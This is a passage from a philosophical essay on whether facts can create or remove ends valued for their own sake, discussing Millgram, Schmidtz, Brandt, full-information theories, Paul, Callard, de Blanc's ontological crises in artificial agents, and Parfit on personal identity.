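Millgram's main example is an acquaintance, Michelle, who looked after plants in offices. One tree had lost almost all its leaves, and she decided to revive it because a new one would be expensive. When the leaves came back, she was thrilled. She found that she liked bringing living things back to health, and she wanted her next job to involve it.

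Michelle started with an instrumental reason, saving her employer money. She then took a step that Millgram compares to induction and later called practical induction. Just as we conclude from several cases that something is generally true, we can conclude from finding particular things desirable that things of that kind are worth wanting. By her own account, she ended up wanting to tend trees for its own sake.

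One objection is that Michelle had wanted pleasure all along and had discovered a new means to it. Millgram replies that pleasure is related to wanting as conviction is related to believing. When you open the refrigerator and see milk, you become convinced that there is milk, but you looked inside to find out about the milk, not to feel convinced. Similarly, he thinks Michelle's pleasure was a sign that reviving the tree was worth doing, not her goal.

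He makes the same point about displeasure with the case of Pat, a dancer who supported herself by waitressing. She kept losing jobs, cried all the time and concluded that she must be doing the wrong thing. On the first day of another job, she quit before taking an order. She said she gave up waitressing because she had learned from her misery that it was wrong for her, and not in order to end the misery.

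The comparison between pleasure and conviction is weakest where people disagree. Everyone who looks in the refrigerator sees the milk, but many people would find tending Michelle's tree tedious. Millgram answers that different things are desirable for different people, and he accepts that pleasure can mislead, as it does with drug addicts. But we can check whether there is milk by pouring it, while the only checks on Michelle's pleasure seem to be further reactions, her own or other people's. That makes it hard to tell whether she has discovered that trees are worth tending or has simply come to like tending them.

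This difficulty matters to the rational version of the stability claim. If pleasure is evidence that something is worth wanting, Michelle would have made a mistake by enjoying the work and concluding nothing from it, but not if pleasure merely causes new wants. The difficulty matters much less to the empirical version, because either way she came to want something new for its own sake. However, she learned that she enjoyed the work by doing it, and a leaflet about reviving trees might not have changed what she wanted.

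### Choosing an end because it is useful to have one

Schmidtz's argument uses only ordinary reasoning about means. In his example, a teenager named Kate has no idea what to do with her life but badly wants to settle on something. She decides that becoming a surgeon would give her the kind of career she wants, and goes to medical school. She eventually comes to care about surgery for its own sake.

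Schmidtz calls Kate's teenage goal of settling on a career a maieutic end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because people achieve such an end by coming to have other ends. He argues that surgery can be a terminal value for her even if she chose it as a means to that goal, because her reason for choosing an end can differ from her later reason for pursuing it. He may have cultivated his own love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but it doesn't follow that he will stop wanting to write when he retires.

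His best evidence that chosen ends can become terminal values is an example about marriage. Kate wanted to find somebody to share her life with, and she became devoted to the man she married. Her husband then died in a car accident. If she had valued him only as a way of having someone to live for, she could simply look for someone else. But she remains devoted to him in particular, and nobody else can take his place.

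Schmidtz also explains how people can compare possible ends before they have them. Kate enjoys playing jazz guitar, but all her friends find her playing intolerable, so it is unlikely to give her the sense of competence that surgery does. A goal can also be too easy, overwhelming, or damaging to a person's ability to care about anything else. These comparisons all depend on the more general end of having things to live for. Schmidtz tries to justify that end too, by arguing that having things to live for helps us survive and that surviving lets us pursue them.

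The circle shows how ends can support one another, but it won't persuade someone who cares about nothing, not even survival. Schmidtz concedes that people with no desire to live would need some other desire to get started. He also says he has shown how choosing a final end can be rational, but not whether the end itself is. So his argument doesn't refute Hume, but it does show that a fact, such as that surgery would suit her, can give Kate a good reason to acquire a new terminal value.

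### Was the desire there all along?

Hume's followers can reply that each of these people began with a desire. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motivations she already has. He counted loyalties and emotional habits as motivations, and he allowed deliberation to include imagination and specification. The example of the entertaining evening is his. Sinhababu takes a similar view of how reasoning produces new desires.

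This is a good answer about the student and Kate. The student wanted a good career, Kate wanted to settle on a career, and neither would have got anywhere without that desire. But those desires explain only where their reasoning began. Kate's teenage wish explains why she went to medical school, but not why she still cares about surgery thirty years later, long after settling on a career. A follower of Hume can accept that she has a new terminal value, and even that she was rational to acquire it. The reply therefore defends Hume's view of reasoning, but not the claim that people's ends stay the same.

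It works less well for the woman who generalised her concern about suffering. Her three specific desires don't by themselves give her a reason to add a fourth, so Hume's follower may have to say that she also wanted her desires to be coherent. Few people seem to want that. *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation* suggests a reply, arguing that rationality requires a desire about one's other desires if it makes them more unified. But if reason requires this desire, Hume was wrong to think that reason places no requirements on what we want, and if it doesn't, a woman who never unifies her desires makes no mistake.

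Michelle is the hardest case for the reply, because the only desire we know she started with was to save money. Critics would have to find another, and Millgram uses an example to show how such attempts tend to go. He imagines wanting a blender, then deciding he would prefer a food processor. A critic says he must really have wanted an impressive kitchen appliance. When he decides to spend the money on expensive spices instead, the critic says he must really have wanted excitement in the kitchen. After further changes of mind, the critic ends up attributing to him a desire for happiness or pleasure. Millgram thinks happiness is too empty to guide anyone until they have worked out what it consists in, and he has already argued that pleasure is usually not the goal.

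A more careful reply uses the definition of desire in Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001), which defends the view that means can be more or less rational but ends can't. Roughly, the definition is that something is dear to a person if she would be pleased when she fully and vividly imagined it. A loving father's children are therefore dear to him even while he is mending a tap and not thinking about them. Michelle may likewise have wanted to revive trees before she ever touched one, since she might have been delighted if she had fully imagined doing it.

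But the two cases differ, because the father's love shows as soon as someone mentions his children, while Michelle may have been unable to imagine the satisfaction of reviving a tree until she had done it. If so, saying that she already had the desire means only that she would acquire it if she had the right experience, which could be said of anyone who comes to want something new.

A better test is to look for the attention and feelings that Sinhababu associates with desire. If Michelle had always stopped to look at struggling plants and felt sad when they died, we could reasonably say that the job revealed a desire she already had. If she had paid them no attention for years, it would be more natural to say that she acquired a new one.

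### A theorem about refining values

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, free information can't lower a rational person's expected utility. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a similar result for people who are uncertain what they value. They model refining one's values as splitting an option into more specific versions and deciding how much each is worth.

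The student, for example, may value physiotherapy at 60 without having distinguished work in a sports clinic from work on a stroke ward. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values she will give to the two versions after thinking about them, and let q be the probability of the first version if she becomes a physiotherapist. The theorem has these conditions:

- The option she refines is one of the best she can currently see.
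- Its present value to her equals the value she expects to give it after refinement, which is the expected value of q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂. London and Mohseni call this the refinement reflection principle.
- She thinks there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ.
- Both versions have a probability above zero.
- Refinement costs nothing, or next to nothing.

If all of these hold, refining first has a higher expected utility than acting straight away. Suppose the two kinds of work are equally likely if she doesn't choose between them. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that, after reflection, she will value one at 80 and the other at 40, though she can't say which. Otherwise she will value both at 60. The average is 60 in either case, as the reflection principle requires. But if she reflects first, she can choose the kind of work she values more, so she has an equal chance of getting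 80 or 60, which raises her expected utility to 70.

The proof relies on the fact that the larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and is greater if the numbers differ and both have some weight. If reflecting itself subtracted more than 10 on the same scale, the student would do better to skip it. London and Mohseni show that when each refinement subtracts the same amount and brings a smaller expected gain than the one before, she should stop once the next gain would be less than that amount.

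Refinement can also help when ends conflict. A man who values both honesty and kindness may think he must either praise a friend's bad novel or say that it is bad. If he considers more specific ways of telling the truth, he may find one that is both kinder and more honest than anything he had thought of, so he doesn't have to decide which value matters more. London and Mohseni prove that there is some chance of finding such an option if the person's beliefs allow that one might exist.

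They say that inquiry can "alter values themselves", but also that the changes they model come from specifying commitments a person already endorses. The second description fits the mathematics better. In their model, the person's starting utilities are a coarse part of the utilities of an ideal agent who has already considered every distinction. The person fills in values for options she had never considered separately. She may also revise the value of the original option, but she can't expect that value to go up or down on average.

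Their opening example doesn't require any change of ends either. An arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and each thinks that whatever one gains the other must lose. Then they discover that the arborist wants the seeds to grow more trees and the baker wants the rind for pastries, so both can have what they want. But the seeds and the rind are means to ends that each of them could have had from the start.

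The theorem applies only to people who satisfy the reflection principle, which requires their present valuations to match, on average, those they expect to have later. The woman who feared that a year on a cattle ranch would end her concern for animals doesn't satisfy it, because she expects to value helping animals less afterwards than she does now. The theorem therefore gives her no reason to take the job.

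## Can long exposure to facts create or remove a desire for something in itself?

The woman offered a year on a cattle ranch was afraid of what living there would do to her, not of anything she might read about cattle. The American philosopher Richard Brandt thought that facts alone could create or remove a desire if a person went over them often and vividly enough, and he described a procedure for this in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). If the procedure works on desires for things in themselves, the empirical version of the stability claim is false.

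### Brandt's procedure

Brandt called the procedure cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett describes it in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* as repeatedly bringing relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times. It is different from the school of therapy with the same name. Brandt kept only the parts of therapists' practice that presented facts and logic to the patient. He ruled out evaluative language, rewards and punishments, artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, and the influence of anyone's prestige, because any of these could introduce someone else's values.

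He applied the procedure to intrinsic desires, which he had defined in an earlier paper as desires that would persist even if the person ignored the probable consequences of what she wanted. In his terms, a desire is irrational if it would not survive vivid awareness of facts the person could know, and rational otherwise. He proposed that philosophers could replace "good" with "rationally desired" and lose nothing important.

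Brandt expected exposure to facts to change our desires because he thought we learn many of them by association. If something neutral keeps occurring with something pleasant, we come to like the neutral thing too, and the liking spreads to whatever resembles it. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes three ways of unlearning such a liking. In counterconditioning, something unpleasant replaces the pleasant thing. In inhibition, the neutral thing keeps occurring on its own until it no longer attracts us. In discrimination, which mattered most to Brandt, we remind ourselves how the thing we like differs from things that resemble it.

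*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of Piper's book, describes children who associate playing with their parents' disapproval and grow up averse to relaxation and humour. The friends of one such adult might invite him to play cards every Friday. He might know that nobody will punish him and that an evening off would do him no harm, but still find the idea of playing distasteful. His distaste would be intrinsic by Brandt's definition, because it doesn't depend on what he thinks playing would lead to.

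Now he tries the procedure. Whenever he gets an invitation, he remembers his father's face when he was caught with his toy soldiers. He reminds himself that his father hated noise, and that his hosts are different people, in a different house, who like him. He also pictures the evening in detail, and repeats all this every week for months. If Brandt is right, the association between play and punishment weakens each time he notices the difference, and eventually the thought of cards no longer repels him.

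He has learned nothing new about what playing leads to, since he knew from the start that nobody would punish him. So if his distaste fades, going over the facts has changed what he wants in itself. A defender of stability might say that deep down he must have expected punishment. But if he has always encouraged his own children to play and never worried about what would happen to them, there is little sign of this hidden belief apart from the distaste it is supposed to explain.

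Some of the desires that Brandt considered mistaken are weaker counterexamples to the stability claim because they rest on false beliefs. Piper describes someone who wants to become a stockbroker because he thinks it will satisfy his parents' wish for his financial security, and who then discovers that they care more about his happiness. Giving up that desire would be a change of means, which the stability claim predicts. Other mistaken desires come from advertising or cultural bias, such as a dislike of a low-prestige job that might be satisfying. People also generalise from untypical examples, as when a single bite leaves someone afraid of all dogs. Severe deprivation in childhood can also produce a lasting drive, such as a need to get rich in someone who grew up poor.

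Piper doubts that thinking about childhood poverty would get rid of the need to be rich. Such thoughts might even strengthen the need, because the person could congratulate himself on how far he had come. Brandt conceded that people learn some desires so firmly at an early age that nothing can extinguish them, and his definition counts these desires as rational. Sennett thinks counting them as rational is a serious mistake, because an alcoholic's desire to drink would then be rational even if he kept drinking after losing his family, job and friends. Brandt's concession also limits what his theory implies about the stability of values. If people's deepest desires resist the facts, new information might still change mainly instrumental values, even if not only those.

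Brandt's evidence is also weaker than it looks. He relied on therapies that combined facts with other methods, and Sennett objects that he credited the facts alone. If a patient overcomes a fear after discussing it with a therapist she trusts, who also teaches her to relax, we can't tell whether the facts would have been enough.

Brandt had the opposite worry, that his procedure might count too many desires as irrational. Almost any learned liking could conceivably weaken if we kept reminding ourselves how its object differs from whatever first gave us pleasure. His examples include a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. He answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that the procedure *would* actually diminish it. Piper replies that this is no distinction, since what would happen is as hypothetical as what conceivably could. But the two do seem different.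 A wine glass would break if I dropped it on a stone floor, and a steel pan would not, even if I never drop either. Piper is right, though, that Brandt could not tell in advance which desires would fade; someone would have to try the procedure to find out.

Even if long exposure to facts could change what someone wants for its own sake, the rational version of the stability claim could still be true. Brandt's theory counts an end as rational if it survives full exposure to the facts, so the theory can't show that anyone who knows the facts is mistaken to keep an end. If the man went over his childhood every Friday for ten years and still disliked cards, Brandt would have no further criticism. Sennett complains that the theory considers only how a person responds to the facts, not how he should.

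### What would people want if they knew everything?

Brandt was one of many philosophers who have defined what is good for a person by what she would want if she were fully informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the better of two pleasures is the one that people who know both prefer. What people actually want is an unreliable guide to what is good for them. For example, a woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that the two of them are incompatible.

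Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how desire theories of well-being become more and more demanding as they are revised to deal with ignorance. If whatever I desire is good for me, then a drug I want is good for me even if it has long-term harms I don't know about. We could instead say that what is good for me is what I would desire if I had all the information. But I would also have to understand the information, and I might have to experience the possible lives open to me to know how they would affect me. By then my informed self may be very unlike me. An uneducated labourer's informed self might have learned mathematics and come to love difficult proofs, which tells us little about what would be good for the labourer. Peter Railton therefore treated the informed self as an adviser. On this view, what is good for the labourer is what his informed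 self would want him to want in his actual situation.

Full-information theories need information to do more than correct beliefs about means. Learning that a bottle contains petrol rather than gin can stop a thirsty man from drinking it, but a fact about means can't make something good for him unless it serves what he already wants. Sobel imagines that he has no desire to eat pineapple now but would love it if he tasted it. He thinks that eating it could still benefit him, and a full-information theory implies this only if knowing the taste would give him a new desire.

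David Enoch objected that philosophers who think desires make things good have no reason to prefer informed desires. He compared informing a desire to replacing a watch's battery, which makes the watch more accurate only because the correct time does not depend on what the watch shows. Sobel answered that a person who misunderstands what something is like wants it only as she "falsely imagined" it, while accurate information gives her a desire for the thing as it is. This explains why someone might trust her informed desires more without assuming that they match an independent standard of goodness.

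But perhaps Sobel wanted pleasant tastes all along, and pineapple would only be a new means to them. Sobel discusses Donald Hubin's similar view that disappointment at getting something is a sign that the person never had an intrinsic desire for it. This explanation is plausible for fruit but less so for Rosati's (1995) example of choosing between a religious life and a secular one, because someone who changes from one to the other may also change her mind about what makes a life go well.

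### Facts that change the judge

Velleman (1988) objected to Brandt's theory on the grounds that a fact's vividness depends on the medium that conveys it. Piper imagines being 20 and knowing that at 60 she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but finding 60 too far away to worry about. A table of death rates, a photograph of a tumour and an afternoon with a dying smoker could all convey the same risk to her, and perhaps only the afternoon would stop her from smoking. If no medium is the correct one, there may be no single answer to what she would want after considering the risk vividly. And if only the afternoon changed her mind, the information alone would not explain the change, since the table contained it too.

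Sobel's own objection, from the 1990s, was that nobody could accurately compare all of her possible first kisses, because after the first few she could no longer experience one as someone who had never kissed anybody. In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern describes two ways an adviser might try to get round this. She could live all the possible lives in a row and remember them, but then she would bring memories of earlier lives into later ones. Or she could forget each life before starting the next, but then her verdicts at different times might conflict. Gwern replies that these problems are fatal only if the adviser must never make a mistake. That helps with kisses, where a rough comparison would do, but it doesn't answer Sobel's deeper point, quoted in Murphy (1999), that we value things as we do largely because of the very limitations that full information would remove.

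Rosati made a similar point. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, choosing between two lives can be quite unlike choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, because neither flavour changes the eater's tastes. Someone deciding whether to live with sympathetic attention to others or to be stubbornly insensitive to them is deciding which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

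Rosati also doubted that we would care what such an adviser wanted for us. To understand how a tactless person hurts her friends, the adviser must be able to feel for them. A tactless person who lacks that feeling may be no more moved by the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would be by the wishes of an imaginary self who loves it. In the thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that people are already motivated in part by their ideals about what to become. A tactless woman who wished she were kinder might therefore listen to the adviser, though one who was proud of her bluntness probably would not.

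Norlin thinks Rosati showed only that the ideal adviser is very hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments don't count against a more modest theory, based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. That seems right, and the modest theory is also closer to what happens when real people learn things.

Railton and his critics both accept that information can change what people want for its own sake, so neither side defends the empirical claim that it changes only instrumental values. Railton's view depends on such changes, and his critics object that enough information would change people so much that their new wants would have no authority. Both sides argue from imagined cases, so their agreement is not evidence about how often what people want for its own sake really changes.

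### Changing by living with something

L. A. Paul has applied similar ideas to real decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people what something is like, which they couldn't have learned any other way, and also changes them personally, for example by altering their core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time teaches someone a new flavour, but it probably won't change her goals in life. Paul's main example of a transformative experience is having a child.

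Some philosophers think prospective parents can know more than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman points out that looking after a much younger sibling gives someone evidence about what being a parent is like. Paul answers that becoming a parent may not be transformative for such a person, because the transformation happened earlier.

The stability claim depends more on what causes the change than on whether anyone could have foreseen it. The encyclopedia notes that new knowledge might cause a personal transformation or merely accompany it. Suppose a man who was indifferent to children adopts a baby and becomes devoted to her. Learning what it is like to have a child depend on him may have led him to care about her for her own sake. In that case, information in a broad sense gave him a new end. Or months of feeding and carrying her may have produced his devotion, and he would have become just as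 devoted if he had known exactly what to expect. In that case, the experience changed his ends but the information in it did not. It is hard to think of an experiment that could separate these explanations, because nobody gets the knowledge without spending months caring for a child.

Agnes Callard uses the term "aspiration" for slower changes that people bring about on purpose. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur can't yet taste what connoisseurs taste. He starts learning for a "proleptic" reason, meaning a provisional one that points to a good he doesn't yet fully grasp.

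The student who found string quartets dull and came to love them may have been an aspirant. Suppose she took the course because she suspected that there was more in the music than she could hear. If she had only wanted pleasure, she could have had more of it right away from songs she already liked. She didn't yet want to hear quartets for their own sake either, because they bored her. During the term, she learned to follow the viola, noticed when a theme returned in another key and started to look forward to it. The facts in the lectures helped her partly because she was trying to care about the music. A classmate who took the course for the credits could have learned the same facts, got the same grade and never listened to a quartet again.

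Callard thinks aspirants can be rational from the start, although they don't yet fully understand what they are aiming at. If so, the student had a reason to acquire her new end, and the reason was the music itself, not a further goal like Kate's wish to settle on a career. But this doesn't make the classmate irrational, so it doesn't refute the rational version.

Richard Pettigrew asks how people should choose when the choice is likely to change their values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate, he says that he spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might have favoured remaining childless, while his values as a parent might favour adopting. He proposes that people in this position should think of themselves as a group of past, present and future selves, and decide on behalf of them all. Future selves deserve some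 weight because they will live with the decision, and past selves may deserve some if they made sacrifices for the present one.

Suppose a man values life without children at 60 and life as a parent at 40. If he adopts, he will come to value life as a parent at 80, and if he doesn't, his values will stay the same. Suppose also that he ignores his past selves and gives his present self a weight of 0.4 and his future self 0.6. Adopting then scores (0.4 × 40) + (0.6 × 80) = 64, and not adopting scores 60. If he swaps the weights, adopting scores 56 and not adopting still scores 60. Pettigrew accepts that his argument does not settle the exact weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that this method treats a person's future selves like other people, and that it may be impossible to compare the values of different selves on one scale.

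Pettigrew assumes that values change, so his method can't show that they do. He does mention research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of their new country. Emigrants learn many facts, but they also get new neighbours, colleagues and customs, and Bardi attributes the shift to the change in their whole social environment.

### Are the new values really new?

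Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that people with limited minds are bound to acquire new values. Nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, so people sometimes meet situations they have never considered and have no attitude towards. Ammann counts forming an attitude to such a situation as a change in values.

This inference from a new situation to a new end is too quick. A woman who hears about laboratory-grown meat for the first time may approve of it at once because she has always cared about animals. Ammann also requires that a genuine change in values could have gone another way, but changes in instrumental values often meet this requirement too. In one of Ammann's examples, someone who likes chocolates wants a yellow box until he learns it is empty. If the box had been full, he would have kept wanting it.

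Ammann's argument about childhood is better. Children have no views on many of the things they will care about as adults, and it would be strange to say that a six-year-old already has all of her adult values in a hidden form. Ammann adds that the theory of hidden values predicts nothing, since we can't tell what they are until they appear. But Ammann's example is less convincing. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or to believe that a strong state best keeps the peace. These adults could share the end of reducing violence and disagree only about how to do it. Their ends would differ if the pacifist refused to use violence even when it would prevent more violence.

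In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of their podcast *Minds Almost Meeting*, Callard and the economist Robin Hanson disagree about whether people can question their values the way they question their beliefs. Hanson starts with the fact, which Brandt would have liked, that we picked up most of what is in our heads hastily, from parents, films and so on, without considering the alternatives. He thinks knowing this should make us willing to revise our values, and that we could begin by checking whether they are consistent across our choices.

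Callard replies that finding a conflict doesn't tell us which value to give up. If she loves buying dresses and also wants space in her bedroom, she still has to decide which matters more. Hanson answers that the same is true of beliefs, because we always hold some of them fixed while we question others. This is a good answer, but it means that people using his method criticise each value on the basis of others they keep, which a follower of Hume could accept.

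Callard also argues that we can doubt only what might be true or false. In her view, valuing something involves believing it is valuable, but also being disposed to want it and to have feelings about it, such as a sense of loss. For example, she believes square dancing is valuable but has no interest in doing it. A fact may therefore refute the belief without changing the desire or the feelings. She thinks people can improve their values, but mainly by coming to value something more fully, after which other values may become less prominent.

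If she is right, we should expect Brandt's procedure to work unevenly. The man who dislikes cards might need only one evening to stop believing that there is anything wrong with playing, and still feel the distaste for years.

### Caused but not justified?

A defender of the rational version can accept that all these people acquired or lost ends and reply that information caused the changes without justifying them. Noggle's *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* (1995) illustrates the difference with two cases. Jack gets an urge to bark like a dog whenever he sees someone in a necktie, because a psychologist kidnapped and conditioned him. Jill wants to bark at people in neckties because in her culture mourners wear them, and barking is the customary way to greet mourners. The custom gives Jill a reason for wanting to bark, whereas the conditioning caused Jack's urge without giving him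 a reason for it.

Piper thinks Brandt's procedure is too similar to what happened to Jack. In her view, Brandt confused conditioning with deliberation, so his theory can distinguish psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, but not rational desires from irrational ones. Loeb (1995) similarly blames the failure of full-information theories on their causal approach.

Accurate information can change desires without justifying the change. A woman who watches hours of real footage of dog attacks may come to hate dogs, though most dogs have never attacked anyone. But the man who dislikes cards doesn't seem to be in Jack's position. A drug might remove his distaste too, but the facts he goes over every Friday are evidence. He may have taken the distaste as a sign that there was something bad about playing, and its history gives him grounds for thinking that it shows only what his father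 was like. If he had learned instead that his distaste began after he watched his brother gamble away a house, the same amount of reflection might have left it unchanged.

Still, discrediting his distaste doesn't show that he must give it up. He could know where it came from and still not enjoy playing, and it is hard to see what mistake he would be making. Many people love Christmas carols for equally accidental reasons.

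Facts can also support a new end without requiring it. Shemmer imagines someone whose fully informed self converts to a religion, where the information permits the conversion but doesn't require it. Suppose such a man comes to want to worship God for its own sake rather than for a place in heaven, while his sister reads the same books and remains secular. He may have good reasons for his new life, and she may have made no error in rejecting it. Both outcomes are consistent with the rational version, since it rules out only a fact that would oblige her to follow him. If the books changed him, though, he is a counterexample to the empirical version.

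## What happens to an end when the thing it concerns turns out not to exist?

Suppose the man who converted, and came to want to worship God for its own sake, later concludes that God does not exist. He has learned that there is nobody to worship, but nothing new about what worship leads to. When the earthquake destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, the shopper could order some elsewhere, but this man has no other way to achieve his end.

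People want things under some description, and the description may turn out to fit nothing, or something quite different from what they had in mind. Hume allowed that passions can rest on this kind of mistake. Because the mistake need not be about means, facts can bear on ends in at least this way.

A defender of the stability claim can answer with the expected-utility formula. The man may give the outcome "I serve God" as high a utility as ever but assign it a probability of zero. He would then still have the end, but it would no longer affect his choices. We could check by asking what he would do if he learned that God existed after all. Some former believers would be overjoyed and go back to church. Others would still want nothing to do with God, and they have lost the end along with the belief.

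This case poses little problem for the rational version of the claim. The man can keep his end, in the sense of still wishing there were a God to serve, but it would be a mistake to go on pursuing it when he doesn't believe God exists.

### Fitting an old goal to a new model of the world

The formula also assumes that he can still describe the outcome he wanted. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) asks what an artificial agent should do when it can no longer describe its goal. De Blanc imagines an agent that uses classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may be unable to tell which states of the world meet its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology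 is an agent's model of what the world contains.

His proposal is to keep the old utility function and build a map, φ, from states in the new model to states in the old one. The utility of a new state s is then

U_new(s) = sum over all old states o of φ(o|s) × U_old(o)

where φ(o|s) is the probability that the map assigns to old state o when the agent is in new state s.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth square has a utility of 1 and the others 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program searched for the map under which the two models agreed best about what each step would do and what the agent would see. The best result from ten runs was roughly this:

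| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about a half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The fifth square gets a utility of 1 and the rest get 0, so the agent walks to the right end, as most people would expect.

The result is harder to accept if we change the goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second square from the left, the same map would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5. The agent would then half-value a square it had never known about, which its old goal doesn't imply. The 0.5 comes from the rule for matching the two models. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and doesn't claim that this rule is the only reasonable one. Broadie had a similar objection to specification.

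De Blanc ended by suggesting that someone find out how humans solve the problem. In *Ontological crisis in humans*, Wei Dai (2012) doubts that we have solved it. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster upgrades its model of the world to particle physics, which contains no coins, and the robot crashes. People's everyday models are like the robot's original one. They contain oneself, other people and inert matter, and they represent pain as a label attached to a person, although physics has no such labels.

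Dai thinks that people avoid crashing because they keep their old model of the world, along with the wants that depend on it, and use physics when they need a better prediction. One commenter replied that learning about atoms had never made it hard to eat an apple. Dai worries about a future in which people might have a huge number of copies of themselves, and someone who wanted to survive would have to decide which copies counted. He also says there may be no principled way to translate old wants into a new model.

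LessWrong's entry *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith as a clear human example, but Dai disagrees. He thinks a believer's model of the world is much like an atheist's, except that the atheist's has no gods. He seems right about the model, since a former believer can still describe almost everything else she wants. But a small change in a model can have a large effect on someone's goals. Another commenter considered people who put avoiding God's displeasure before everything else. Since almost any choice has some tiny chance of displeasing God, their other wants hardly affect what they do. If they stop believing in God, those other wants decide everything, so such people could change their whole lives without acquiring a new end.

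### Three possible outcomes

Consider a woman who has run her parish food bank for twenty years because she wants to serve God, and who then stops believing.

- Her end could disappear. She hands over the keys and finds that she doesn't much care who runs the place.
- She could carry it over to the nearest substitute, such as humanity or the natural world, and serve that with the same devotion.
- She could discover that it had rested on a deeper end. She had wanted people to have enough to eat all along, and had obeyed God because she thought he knew best how to help them.

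Some people who think that ends are stable say that a person who seems to lose an end has only discovered a deeper one. On their view, a priest who loses his faith had always wanted to be happy and to help others, and he obeyed God as a way of doing so. If they say this about every case in advance, they are only relabelling the lost end as a means. But we can test the claim on the woman by asking what she would have done while she still believed.

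Would she have closed the food bank and entered a convent if she had become convinced that God wanted her to, and that the town would go hungrier? If she would have refused, feeding people was probably the deeper end. If she would have gone, however sadly, serving God was not her means to feeding people. She may have wanted both for their own sake. In that case she could lose her faith, keep the food bank open and seem unchanged to everyone who knew her, although one of her two ends had disappeared.

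A defender could look for a still deeper end, such as the woman's wish to serve something greater than herself. This would be plausible if she had always been drawn to great causes. But if God was the only one that ever moved her, the wish is as empty as the desire for happiness that Millgram's critic fell back on.

People can also be wrong about what their ends depend on. One commenter on Dai's post described being depressed for about two weeks after concluding that the universe had no meaning. The commenter then decided that being built to care about things was basis enough for caring about them, and went on to love life more than before. Apparently, the commenter's ends had never depended on the universe having meaning.

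Some people recover more slowly. *Living Between Two Different Worlds* (Björkmark, Nynäs and Koskinen, 2021) reports on interviews with 18 people who had left strict religious communities in Finland, and describes how life afterwards could involve guilt, sorrow and even existential suffering. We would expect this if an end had disappeared and left nothing in its place. But people who leave such groups may also lose friends and family, which would be painful even if all their ends had not changed.

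### Parfit's change of mind about death

Most people want to go on living, and many want it for its own sake. Derek Parfit came to think that this end, too, rests on a mistake about what exists. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he imagines an operation in which surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, since they are two people, and neither has a better claim than the other, so he must have ceased to exist. Yet his relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. Parfit concluded that personal identity is not what matters. We assume that a future person must either be us or not be us, but he thought this could be true only if we had something like an indivisible soul.

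Velleman's *So It Goes* quotes Parfit's account of how the conclusion affected him. His life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and when he changed his view, the walls disappeared. "I now live in the open air," he wrote. He said he had become less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about other people's lives.

This is hard to explain as the discovery of a deeper end. The obvious candidate is psychological continuity, the chain of memories and intentions that links a person to his later self. But if Parfit had cared only about continuity all along, his concern should have stayed the same, because he expected just as much continuity after changing his mind as before. A more natural explanation is that he transferred his concern to the nearest substitute and lost some of it in doing so.

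Parfit also thought his argument gives everyone a reason to care less about their own continued existence. He told Cogito that he rejected the view, usually ascribed to Hume, that the facts place no constraint on what we care about. If he was right, the rational version of the stability claim is false. The philosopher Mark Johnston held instead that metaphysics is always irrelevant to our practical concerns. In Johnston's favour, children fear death long before they have any theory of the self, so the fear may not depend on one.

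Parfit distinguished between metaphysics changing our attitudes and changing only our beliefs about whether those attitudes are justified. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) looked for a change in attitudes among people whose religion teaches that there is no lasting self. They surveyed 520 people, including 60 Tibetan monks in training, 200 lay Tibetans and 101 Americans. Participants rated how far they would be the same person in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). The Americans averaged 78.7, the lay Tibetans 49.0 and the monks 6.1. Every monk answered 0 for five years. In a partly overlapping sample, 95 percent of the monks said they coped with the prospect of death by reminding themselves that no self stays the same anyway.

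The researchers predicted that the monks would fear death least, but the monks feared it more than any other group. They were also the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer. Jarrett (2018) reports in *Is death still frightening if you believe the self is an illusion?* that they especially feared the annihilation of the self, the fear that the doctrine should remove.

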